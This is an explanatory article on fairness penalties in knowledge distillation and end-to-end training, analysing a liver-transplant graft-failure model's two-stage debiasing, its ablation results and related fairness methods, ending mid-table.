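# Two-stage debiasing in distillation and end-to-end training: how it works and when it helps

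## What are fairness penalties, distillation and training stages?

Two-stage debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its predictions differ less between demographic groups. It suits models built in two steps. In the first, called knowledge distillation, a network learns to imitate an existing model. In the second, called end-to-end training, the combined system trains on the real task. In each step, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Two-stage debiasing adds a fairness penalty to the loss in both steps. The penalty grows with the gap between groups, so the algorithm can lower the loss by narrowing the gap as well as by predicting better. *Fairly Predicting Graft Failure in Liver Transplant for Organ Assigning* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for a model that predicts whether a transplanted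 liver will fail.

### Teachers, students and temperature

The model that serves as the example is the teacher, and the model that copies it is the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

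p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. For a photograph of a BMW, a teacher might produce logits of 6 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and −2 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order is the same, but the wrong answers now have enough probability for the student to learn that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. These flattened probabilities are the soft targets. The student trains at the same high temperature, then runs at T = 1 once training is finished.

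Soft targets can give a student a lot of information about what its teacher has learned. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors and a smaller one that made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set, after the researchers corrected a single constant that kept its score for that class too low. So a student can learn patterns from its teacher that are absent from its own data, and nothing in the procedure limits these to useful patterns. The effect depends on the targets being soft. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that when hard labels replaced the teacher's probabilities, the student lost the advantage of learning well from little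 data.

Most distillation also uses the true labels. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, write the combined loss as

L = a × distillation loss + (1 − a) × classification loss

The first part compares the student's softened probabilities with the teacher's, and the second compares its ordinary probabilities with the correct answers. The student learns only from the teacher when a = 1 and only from the correct answers when a = 0. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the second part had a considerably lower weight than the first.

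At high temperatures, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each student logit z is roughly (z − v) / (N T²), where v is the teacher's logit, N is the number of classes, and both sets of logits average zero. High-temperature distillation therefore amounts to matching the teacher's logits. The gradient also shrinks with the square of T, so the formula gives a value at T = 4 that is one-sixteenth of its value at T = 1. Hinton and colleagues multiply the distillation loss by T² to compensate. Otherwise, changing the temperature would also change the balance between teacher and labels.

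In standard distillation, the teacher's parameters stay fixed throughout, as *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (2026) describes. If the teacher treats groups unequally, its targets reflect this for the whole of distillation, and a fairness penalty in that stage has to pull the student away from the teacher it is copying.

### Measuring a gap between groups

To penalise unequal treatment one has to measure it. Researchers choose a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, and compare the model's predictions across the groups it defines. Two measures recur in work on distillation, and Mohammadshahi and Ioannou define both for a yes/no prediction:

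- Demographic parity difference (DPD) is the largest minus the smallest rate of positive predictions across groups.
- Equalized odds difference (EOD) is the larger of two gaps. One is the gap in true positive rate, the share of real positives that the model flags. The other is the gap in false positive rate, the share of real negatives that it flags by mistake.

A score of zero is perfect on either measure. In an invented example, two models make predictions for everyone in two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 people truly have the outcome, and in group B, 20 do.

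| Model | Group | Real positives | Real negatives | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive prediction rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 | 40 | 48 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | B | 20 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A | 60 | 40 | 42 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 80 | 16 | 28 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

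Model 1 has a DPD of 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28 and an EOD of 0. Model 2 has a DPD of 0 and an EOD of 0.30, the larger of 0.10 and 0.30. Each model is perfectly fair by one measure and clearly unfair by the other.

When groups have different outcome rates, no useful model can score zero on both measures. If a share r of a group has the outcome, the model's positive prediction rate for that group is TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r). When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their positive prediction rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in r, which for Model 1 is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. That product is zero only if the groups have equal outcome rates or if TPR equals FPR, and when TPR equals FPR, the predictions carry no information about the outcome.

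Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, counted this against demographic parity. A model that predicted every case in the table correctly would have a DPD of 0.40. They also objected that parity permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in another, as long as the percentages selected match. Model 2 does this, since 28 of its 44 positive predictions in group B are wrong, compared with 2 of 44 in group A.

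However, equalized odds is measured against recorded outcomes, so if the records are skewed against a group, equal error rates will preserve the skew. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, chose error rates when comparing patients by age because ageing changes the risk of disease. They suggest that demographic parity may fit better where an attribute has no known link to the disease or is a social construct.

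The acronym EOD can also be confusing, because *FairBalance* (2021) and some other work use it for equal opportunity difference, which compares only true positive rates. By that definition, Model 2's EOD is 0.10 instead of 0.30.

### Putting the gap into the loss

A fairness penalty turns such a measure into something that training can reduce. In its simplest form:

total loss = task loss + penalty weight × (gap between groups)²

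Suppose a model has a task loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.28, and other parameter settings would halve the gap but raise the task loss to 0.44. The penalty is the squared gap times a weight. Squaring penalizes large gaps disproportionately, so halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter. With a weight of 1, the total loss is 0.478 for the original settings and 0.460 for the fairer ones, so the fairer settings have the lower total. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.439 and 0.450, and the original settings have the lower total. The weight therefore sets how much extra error to accept for a smaller gap, and somebody has to choose it. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) varied the weight to trace out the best available trade-offs on six datasets.

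The gap that a penalty measures usually differs somewhat from the gap reported in the evaluation. Penalties use predicted probabilities because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, which a count of yes/no decisions does not. *fairret* (2023), a framework for building such penalties, notes that fairness measured on probabilities only approximates fairness of the final decisions. The difference can be large. If everyone in one group scores 0.45, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0, the averages match and a penalty on averages is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags nobody in the first group and half of the second.

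Penalties are one tool among many. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and sorted the methods by where they act:

- Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome (123 publications).
- In-processing changes the training itself (212 publications). Fairness penalties belong here, and so do constraints, which set a limit on unfairness instead of a price.
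- Post-processing changes a finished model or its outputs (56 publications). The method of Hardt and colleagues leaves training alone and afterwards sets different cut-offs for different groups.

Some publications fall under more than one heading. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that reweighting can be a change to the data or part of the training objective. Still, the approaches differ in practice, because an in-processing method needs the sensitive attribute only during training, whereas group-specific cut-offs need it for every new person.

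### Two meanings of "bias"

So far "bias" has meant a gap between demographic groups. Much of the literature on distillation also uses the word for reliance on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but aren't a real reason for it. The standard example, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses throughout, is a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so the model learns to rely on the background and misclassifies a landbird beside a lake.

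*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) measures this second kind of bias by the "spurious gap", the drop in performance between ordinary test data and data on which the shortcut fails. For images, the second figure is performance on the worst subgroup. On average across the paper's experiments, students relied on spurious features more than their teachers did. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that raising the temperature, up to a point, made distilled students fairer by DPD and EOD. Both results can be true because the two teams measured different kinds of bias, even though both used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

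The two kinds overlap. A model may use a patient's age or race as its shortcut, and some authors, including Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, go further and treat unfairness as a direct consequence of spurious correlations. Brown and colleagues tested that link by training many versions of the same medical model, varying how strongly each one encoded the patient's age, and checking whether unfairness rose and fell with the encoding. It did for models detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The link was weak in the original data, with a correlation of −0.22 between the error in predicting age and unfairness. It was strong (−0.67) after the researchers selected the data so that patients with and without the condition differed in age by 11 years.

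For acne, weakening the age encoding made no systematic difference to the unfairness, even though the model was much worse at spotting acne in older patients and acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest. The acne correlation was −0.18 and just missed significance, so the difference from the earlier result is smaller than the labels "significant" and "not significant" imply. But if age were the main shortcut, an 18.6-year difference should have produced a correlation much closer to the earlier −0.67. The gap more likely had other causes, such as too few examples of acne in older skin. A method that removes shortcuts would then leave most of the gap in place, and applying a result about one kind of bias to the other requires separate evidence.

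### What counts as a stage

A training stage is a period of training in which the algorithm updates the same parameters, uses the same data and pushes the outputs towards the same target throughout. By this definition, ordinary distillation with a mixed loss is a single stage, because it uses the teacher's probabilities and the true labels at the same time to update the same parameters.

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, first train the whole network normally, then update only its last layer under a fairness constraint. Sulaiman and Roy (2024), in *The Fairness Stitch*, also start with normal training, but then freeze the network, insert one new layer just before the last, and train only that layer with a fairness penalty, using data they balanced by class and sensitive attribute. Both methods intervene for fairness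 only in the second stage, whereas two-stage debiasing intervenes in each stage. In the liver-transplant model, one penalty applies while a network learns to imitate decision trees, and another applies while the full system learns the transplant outcomes.

Two-stage debiasing uses one family of intervention, in-processing, twice in succession. It is easy to confuse with combining different families. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, examines such combinations under the name "multistage processors", which pair methods such as a change to the data and a correction of the outputs. In that study, "stage" means a place in the pipeline from data to decision.

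Combinations that mix families are more common. Hort and colleagues found 70 publications that combined several methods, of which 47 mixed families and 19 used more than one in-processing method. They sorted the 19 by technique, not timing, so the count does not show how many applied penalties in successive stages.

Evidence about mixed families applies only partly to successive penalties, because these raise a separate problem. Training on the real task in the second stage can undo the first penalty's effect on the parameters trained in the first stage, unless the second stage freezes those parameters.

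## How does the two-step method for liver transplants work, and what did each step add?

Ding and colleagues tried to predict whether a transplanted liver (the graft) will fail, using only what doctors know before the operation, so that an allocation system could estimate the outcome for each possible pairing of patient and organ. Ordinary models predicted failure far more often for some racial groups than for others, so the researchers added a penalty to each training stage. They also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. The results give some support for penalising both stages when the groups are men and women, but very little when they are racial groups.

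### The data and the case against MELD

The records come from the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network and cover 160,360 liver recipients, 41.8% of whom had a graft failure. Ding and colleagues hand-picked 40 features of the recipient and 40 of the donor and organ. Their formal set-up uses race and gender only in the penalties and the evaluation, not as model inputs.

US hospitals rank waiting patients largely by the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD) score. It combines three blood tests (creatinine, bilirubin and a measure of clotting), and a newer version adds sodium. Li, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *FERI*, describe the score as an estimate of the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Ding and colleagues objected that MELD does not account for how patients fare after the transplant, or for the donor and the organ.

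To test the first point, they predicted graft failure from the MELD score alone and got an AUC of 0.505. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence in Post-Liver Transplantation*, a review, includes a study in which MELD had an AUC of 0.50 for graft outcome and a neural network had 0.81.

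MELD measures urgency, and a patient who is close to death without a transplant can do very well with one. The result therefore means only that MELD can't replace a prediction of graft failure, not that it is a bad score. Whether such predictions should influence who gets a liver is a question of policy. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* (Borakati, Agilinko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK was the first country to allocate livers by overall transplant benefit, which takes survival after the operation into account.

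Ding and colleagues also compared 14 groups, formed from seven races and two genders. The correlation between a group's average MELD score and its graft failure rate was only 0.37. This is weak evidence in either direction, because a correlation across 14 data points has to reach about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and because the calculation weights all groups equally, although one has 152 people on the waiting list and another has 89,700.

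A bigger weakness is that the study sets no time limit for graft failure. Li, Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *A Transformer-Based Deep Learning Approach for Fairly Predicting Post-Liver Transplant Risk Factors*, use what appears to be the same cohort of 160,360 and date it from 1987 to 2018. A liver transplanted in 1988 therefore had 30 years in which to fail, while one transplanted in 2017 had about one year. Statisticians call a record censored when observation stops before the event happens, and censoring is very common in transplant data. Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, could tell which kidney lasted longer in only 11,952 of 55,759 pairs of patients who had each received a kidney from the same donor.

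With a plain yes/no label, a model can do well partly by inferring how old a transplant is. The features that Li, Jiang and Zhang list would make this easy, because they include whether the patient joined the waiting list before MELD was introduced and a hepatitis B result that exists only in records from before 25 October 1999. Ding and colleagues don't list their 80 features, so it isn't certain that their model had the same clues. If it did, that would help explain why their AUCs reached about 0.8. *Artificial intelligence in hepatology* reports that four types of model predicted five-year graft survival with AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.65 on 39,189 US donor–recipient pairs.

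All versions of the two-step model use the same label, so the comparison between them is still valid. But the accuracy figures probably overstate how well the model would rank patients waiting for a liver today.

### Turning trees into a network

The most accurate ordinary model in the study was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, with an AUC of 0.809. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree splits patients at hard thresholds, such as a bilirubin level above or below some value, so its output jumps instead of changing smoothly. A gradient-based algorithm therefore can't use a fairness penalty to adjust it. There are other ways to build fairness into trees, but Ding and colleagues chose to transfer what the trees had learned to a neural network, which can be trained with gradients.

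They borrowed the design from Ke, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGBM*, who had built it for tasks such as predicting clicks on adverts. It works as follows:

1. **Encoding.** Lab results and other numbers go in as they are, with zeros for missing values. Each categorical feature, such as blood type, goes in twice. One copy becomes a vector of zeros with a single 1 marking the category. The other becomes an integer and joins the numerical features.
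2. **Training the teacher.** The boosted trees learn to predict graft failure. Each tree sorts every patient into one of its end points, or leaves, and each leaf carries a value. A patient's score is the sum of the values from all the trees.
3. **Training the student.** A network learns to predict which leaf each patient lands in, using only the features that the tree used.
4. **Handling categories.** A separate network turns each category into a short list of trainable numbers, an embedding, and learns how the categories interact.
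5. **Combining.** The final prediction is ŷ = σ(w₁ × y_KD + w₂ × y_Cat). Here y_KD is the score from the distilled network, y_Cat is the score from the categorical network, w₁ and w₂ are trainable weights, and σ squeezes the total into a probability.

Suppose a tree has three leaves with values −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, and a patient lands in the third. The student's target is (0, 0, 1). If the student outputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), its score for the patient is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.53, compared with the tree's score of 0.8.

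With hundreds of trees, this would need a very wide network. Ke and colleagues therefore divide the trees into random groups and compress each group's leaf assignments into a shorter vector, called the leaf embedding. They train the embedding to predict the group's total leaf value, and the student learns to reproduce the embedding.

The student copies how the trees sort patients into clusters, rather than matching probabilities softened by a temperature, as in the distillation that Hinton and colleagues described. If those clusters correlate with race, the student learns them too, even though race is not one of its inputs.

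### Where the penalties act

During distillation, the loss is

L_KD = Σ (student output − leaf target)² + α₁ × (E[y_KD] − E[y_KD | majority])²

and during end-to-end training it is

L = Σ cross-entropy(ŷ, y) + α₂ × (E[ŷ] − E[ŷ | majority])²

E[ ] is an average over the current batch of patients, and "majority" is the largest group. Cross-entropy, a standard task loss, grows as the model gives less probability to the actual outcome. α₁ and α₂ are the penalty weights. Each stage runs for ten passes through the data.

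The two penalties have the same form, but the one used in distillation compares raw scores from the part of the model that copies the trees, while the one used in end-to-end training compares final probabilities. A weight of 1 therefore means something different in each stage. Ding and colleagues don't report either weight.

Whether the distillation penalty can continue during end-to-end training depends on which parameters that stage still changes. In DeepGBM, Ke and colleagues train the trees and leaf embeddings first, then keep them fixed. The distilled network keeps learning throughout end-to-end training. Its loss is a weighted sum of the task loss and the distillation loss, which keeps the network close to the trees while it learns the task. They drop the distillation loss and train on the task alone only later, when new data arrive and the model needs quick updates.

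The end-to-end loss in the transplant study has no distillation term either. If the distilled network keeps learning during end-to-end training, as in DeepGBM, it can drift away from the trees and lose the fairness it gained from the distillation penalty. Only the end-to-end penalty then discourages the fairness gap from returning.

However, Ding and colleagues describe the distilled representations as an input to the end-to-end stage, and they say the end-to-end penalty debiases the categorical network and its embeddings. That description fits a distilled network with frozen parameters. If so, the distillation penalty is the only penalty that affects those parameters, and end-to-end training can only scale the network's contribution through w₁. But they also call the two stages "interleaved", which fits the DeepGBM reading better. The paper doesn't settle which reading is correct, so anyone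 repeating the experiment would have to choose one.

### A penalty of zero with a gap of 0.6

Ding and colleagues want every group to have similar predictions to the majority. Their penalty asks for less than that. Let p be the majority's share of patients, m its average prediction, and o the average prediction for everybody else. Then

E[ŷ] = p × m + (1 − p) × o

E[ŷ] − m = (1 − p) × (o − m)

penalty = (1 − p)² × (o − m)²

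So the penalty is a scaled-down version of the squared gap between the majority and all the minorities pooled together. At p = 0.7 it equals 0.09 × (o − m)². A weight about 11 times as large would make it as strong as a penalty on the squared gap itself, but no weight can fix the problem caused by pooling the minorities.

Suppose the majority makes up 70% of patients and has an average prediction of 0.4, while three minorities of 10% each have averages of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The minorities' pooled average is also 0.4, so the penalty is zero. But if the rates of positive predictions match these averages, the demographic parity difference (DPD) is 0.6. The penalty does nothing to reduce this gap during training, because the slope of a squared term is zero at zero. If instead all three minorities have an average of 0.45, the DPD is only 0.05 but the penalty rises to 0.0002, so the much fairer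 model scores worse on the penalty.

Small groups also have little effect on the penalty, because each minority shifts the overall average in proportion to its size. The smallest race in the 14-group comparison has 400 of about 200,000 people on the waiting list, or 0.2%. If its average prediction were 0.6 above the majority's, the overall average would rise by 0.0012, and the penalty would be about 0.0000014. The DPD would be at least 0.6, because it counts every group equally regardless of size.

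In the figures from Li, Lai and colleagues, grafts failed in 43.2% of White recipients, 44.8% of Black recipients, 35.3% of Hispanic recipients and 33.0% of Asian recipients. The pooled rate for the three non-White groups was 38.3%. If a model's average predictions matched these rates, the gap between the White majority and everyone else would be about five percentage points. The penalty would be only about 0.0002, even though the gap between Black and Asian recipients would be almost 12 points. Training could remove the five-point gap by raising the predictions for Black patients, whose failure rate is already the highest.

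With only two groups there is nothing to pool, and the penalty is zero only when their averages match. It should therefore work better for gender than for race, as it does in the results.

The design's practical advantage is that it needs only two averages per batch, each based on many patients. For other liver transplant outcomes, Li, Jiang and Zhang used a stricter penalty, the highest group average minus the unweighted mean of all the group averages. In the example above, that gives 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 instead of zero, and it can reach zero only when all groups match. But this penalty needs an average for every group in every batch. The "Other" race category makes up 1.2% of patients in their data, so a batch of 256 would contain about three of them, and their average would vary widely from batch to batch.

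### What the ablation found

Ding and colleagues randomly split the data into five parts and tested each model on each part in turn. They report the DPD and the equalized odds difference (EOD). Lower values of both indicate a fairer model.

| Model | AUC | Race DPD | Race EOD | Gender DPD | Gender EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.777 | 0.648 ± 0.017 | 0.834 ± 0.007 | 0.021 ± 0.000 | 0.033 ± 0.001 |
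| Random forest | 0.804 | 0.630 ± 0.030 | 0.703 ± 0.047 | 0.020 ± 0.001 | 0.036 ± 0.001 |
| Boosted trees | 0.809 | 0.637 ± 0.027 | 0.713 ± 0.033 | 0.017 ± 0.000 | 0.031 ± 0.001 |
| Network, distillation penalty only | 0.793 | 0.616 ± 0.041 | 0.745 ± 0.076 | 0.014 ± 0.007 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Network, end-to-end penalty only | 0.792–0.793 | 0.596 ± 0.022 | 0.687 ± 0.038 | 0.016 ± 0.002 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |
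| Network, both penalties | 0.792–0.793 | 0.597 ± 0.015 | 0.662 ± 0.029 | 0.011 ± 0.001 | 0.022 ± 0.003 |

The last two rows show what the distillation penalty adds. For race, the DPD is the same with or without it. The EOD is 0.025 lower with it, but the ± figures are 0.038 and 0.029. If those are standard deviations over the five tests, the standard error of the difference is about 0.021, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

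For gender, the distillation penalty lowers the DPD from 0.016 to 0.011 and the EOD from 0.027 to 0.022, drops of about five and three standard errors. The five training sets overlap, so these multiples overstate the certainty, but the drop in DPD in particular looks real. It is also tiny. A DPD of 0.016 means that the model predicts failure for 16 more people per 1,000 in one gender than in the other, and the penalty lowers that to 11.

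The distillation penalty alone gives erratic results. Its row has the largest spread in all four fairness columns, and its race EOD is higher than that of the boosted trees, though the difference is well within the spread. End-to-end training could cause this variation by undoing the early penalty by a different amount each time. The ablation can't confirm this, because the researchers measured fairness only at the end, not between the stages.

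The paper's conclusion that the results verify "the necessity of the two-step debiasing strategy" is too strong. The end-to-end penalty alone does as well as both penalties together on race DPD, the measure that the penalty targets most directly. The case for using both rests on a difference of half a percentage point in the gender gap.

### How much of the change came from the penalties?

The table has no row for the network without any penalty. The comparison with boosted trees therefore changes both the type of model and the fairness treatment, so part of the improvement might come from the network alone. The choice of model clearly makes some difference, since the models without penalties in the table have race DPDs from 0.630 to 0.648 and gender DPDs from 0.017 to 0.021.

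The missing row also makes it unclear how much the penalties reduce accuracy. AUC fell from 0.809 for the trees to about 0.79 for the network, which Ding and colleagues attribute to making the model fairer. But the AUC is 0.792 or 0.793 whether the network has one penalty or two. If the penalties reduced accuracy much, removing one should have raised the AUC. The network was probably a worse predictor than the trees on these data. That would differ from the original DeepGBM results, in which Ke and colleagues found that the network outperformed boosted trees on all seven datasets, with AUC gains of 0.002 to 0.034 on the six classification tasks. But six of the seven datasets had more than 700,000 records, while the transplant study had 160,360.

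One of the main results also mixes baselines. Ding and colleagues report that, for race, the fairness measures fell by 5.5% on average while AUC fell by only 2.1%. The 2.1% is the drop in AUC from boosted trees (0.809 to 0.792), but the 5.5% matches a comparison with random forest, where DPD fell by 5.2% and EOD by 5.8%. Compared with boosted trees, DPD fell by 6.3% and EOD by 7.2%, an average of 6.7%, so mixing the baselines makes the method look slightly worse than it was. The 32.2% reported for gender does use boosted trees as the baseline.

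The race and gender gaps started at very different sizes, which the percentage changes don't show. After a 6.3% fall, the race DPD is still 0.597. The model predicts failure for one racial group at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than for another, and few people would call that fair. The gender gap was under two points before debiasing.

### Why is the race gap so large?

A DPD near 0.6 is odd because recorded failure rates differ much less between racial groups. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would have a DPD of about 0.12 across the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian groups. Li, Lai and colleagues trained a different type of network to predict graft failure in those four groups, and its race DPD was 0.116 before any fairness treatment. Their table covers 158,449 recipients, the full 160,360 minus the 1,911 in the "Other" category.

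Very small groups most likely explain the size of the gap in the two-step study. The largest-minus-smallest rule uses only the two most extreme rates, and small groups are more likely to have extreme rates. Ding and colleagues refer to seven "main" races, which suggests that the data contain others, and they don't report which categories entered the DPD or the rate in each. The models differ too, so the comparison with the four-group result doesn't isolate the effect of small groups. But logistic regression, random forest and boosted trees all had race DPDs of 0.63 to 0.65, so a quirk of one model can't explain the gap.

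Small groups also make the measure noisy. The smallest of the seven races had 208 recipients with a recorded MELD score, or about 42 in each test. At a positive prediction rate of 0.3, the standard error for 42 people is about 0.07. The EOD is even noisier, because only 58 of those recipients had a graft failure. That is about 12 per test, so one patient changes the group's true positive rate by about eight percentage points. Sampling error of this size can't create a gap of 0.6, but it is as large as most of the differences between versions of the network.

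The weak race result is little evidence for or against using two penalties instead of one. The penalty hardly responds to small groups, while the measure probably depends on them, and adding the same penalty at a second point in training wouldn't change that.

### Equal predictions and equal access to livers

Ding and colleagues penalised unequal rates of predicted failure because they expect patients in different groups to have similar chances of an organ if their predictions are similar. A simulation of kidney allocation in *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation* supports the link between predictions and access. One survival model overestimated how long transplants would last in Black patients and underestimated it in Asian patients. When that model guided allocation, Black patients were more likely to get a kidney and waited less, and the opposite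 was true for Asian patients.

In the same simulation, a decision tree that used almost no information about the patients produced many ties, which the rules broke by waiting time. This left no significant differences between the groups, but fewer patients got a transplant overall and the average wait was longer than under the survival model. A low DPD can also come from an uninformative model. A model that gives everyone the same score has a DPD of zero, so a fairness result means little without an accuracy figure.

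Equal rates of predicted failure may not be what people want from such a tool either. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) reports a survey about a US system that helps doctors decide on kidney offers. Participants preferred two other standards, separation and sufficiency. Separation is the idea behind equalized odds. Sufficiency requires people with the same prediction to have the same average actual outcome, whatever their group. The participants judged the kidney system fair by race and gender but unfair by age.

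The two-step study leaves out age, which may be the larger problem. Li, Jiang and Zhang found a DPD of 0.164 between adults and children in predicted organ rejection, compared with 0.072 for race and 0.058 for gender. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* raises the same concern about age in the UK, where predicted benefit already guides liver allocation.

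### Has anyone repeated the result?

No published replication of the two-step result appears to exist. The closest follow-ups are by Li, Jiang and Zhang, and by Li, Lai and colleagues. Both teams include Kai Zhang and Xiaoqian Jiang, who co-wrote the original paper. Both cite the two-step method, but neither ran it as a comparison.

Li, Jiang and Zhang used their stricter penalty in a single training stage to predict five complications, including rejection, infection and diabetes. The race DPD was between 0.023 and 0.090 without the penalty and about 0.01 or less with it. This relative improvement is far larger than the one from two penalties for graft failure, which suggests that the form of the penalty matters more than the number of stages. However, the complications are rarer than graft failure, the race gaps were already small, and the paper gives no AUC for the penalised models. Some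 of the improvement could have come from flatter, less informative predictions.

FERI, by Li, Lai and colleagues, predicts graft failure itself. It adjusts the weight of each group's loss during training so that the model improves at a similar speed for all groups, rather than penalising a gap between them. The race DPD fell from 0.116 to 0.103, and AUC stayed close to the baseline in every group. The equalized odds figure also fell, from 0.191 to 0.171, but it is the sum of the two error-rate gaps rather than the larger one, so it isn't comparable with the EODs in the ablation.

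Ding (2024), summarising a doctoral dissertation, presents the two-step method as one part of a larger project, then describes FairAlloc, a separate system meant to support doctors' decisions directly. For kidney transplants, Matsuura and colleagues measured the racial fairness of existing survival models without trying to change it. Each of the five models picked the recipient whose kidney would last longer about 60% of the time.

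This lack of follow-up is normal for the field. Borakati and colleagues found 196 studies of AI in liver transplantation up to September 2026. Only 27 tested a model on a group of patients independent of its training data, and only one was a randomised trial, which tested a method for setting drug doses. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of bias in models built on health records. Fifteen tried to reduce the bias, three of them during training, and no hospital had put any of the models into use.

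## How well do fairness penalties during training work in general?

The penalties in the liver-transplant study changed the final model only a little. Larger experiments suggest that a single intervention during training usually narrows the gap it targets, often with little loss of accuracy. But the effect varies widely between datasets and can disappear on new data. On tabular data, a simpler alternative is to train the most accurate model possible and then set a different cut-off for each group.

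### Gap penalties

Some penalties compare a single number per group. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tried several, including one on the difference between two groups' average losses:

total loss = average loss + penalty weight × |loss for group A − loss for group B|

These penalties are easy to compute but depend only on averages. Other penalties compare the full spread of scores. One of them is MinDiff, which comes with the TensorFlow software library and which Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) examined in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. It uses a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

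MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between the groups

In the earlier example where a penalty on averages is zero, everyone in one group scores 0.45, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0. If the similarity of two scores falls with the distance between them along a bell curve of width 0.45, the average similarity is 1 within the first group, 0.57 within the second and 0.61 between them. This gives MMD² = 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so there is still a gap for training to reduce.

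A related penalty, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), measures how strongly the predictions depend on the sensitive attribute. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of in-processing methods, covers 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets and scores each method relative to ordinary training. HSIC did best overall, and was particularly good on tabular data but weaker on images. For most methods, a larger penalty weight reliably gave a smaller gap, so developers can control how much accuracy they trade for fairness.

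On tabular and image data, fairness varied much more than accuracy between repeated runs. Han and colleagues got stable results by reducing the step size on a schedule and stopping training once it was very small.

They also checked whether ordinary models were unfair on these datasets. In one census dataset, the demographic parity difference (DPD) by race was only 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0117 over ten runs, which leaves a penalty almost nothing to improve. Papers also prepare the data differently. On Adult, a popular dataset for predicting income, the accuracies reported in earlier papers differed by up to 17 percentage points, so improvements from separate papers are hard to compare.

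### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the fixed formula for the gap with a second network, the adversary, which tries to guess each person's group from the main model's predictions. The main model trains on

loss = task loss − weight × adversary's loss

so its loss falls when the adversary guesses badly. In some versions the adversary sees the model's internal features instead of its predictions.

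The main model and the adversary train against each other, so the main model's objective keeps changing. A bad guess by the adversary can mean either that the predictions no longer reveal the group or that the adversary is weak. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, standard adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, and changing the penalty's weight did not reliably change the gap between groups. A version that works on internal features had the steadiest fairness of all the methods they tested, so the instability doesn't affect every adversarial design equally.

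More recent results are similarly uneven. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight traditional methods with eight ways of prompting a large language model to make fair predictions from tabular data. The traditional methods were better on average for both fairness and accuracy. Only one of the traditional methods, adversarial training, was purely in-processing. The table gives its results for predicting income (Adult), reoffending (Compas) and loan default (Credit), averaged over three runs.

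| Task | DPD before | DPD after | True positive rate gap before | True positive rate gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.218 | 0.849 | 0.841 |
| Adult, race | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.849 | 0.848 |
| Compas, sex | 0.284 | 0.348 | 0.221 | 0.269 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
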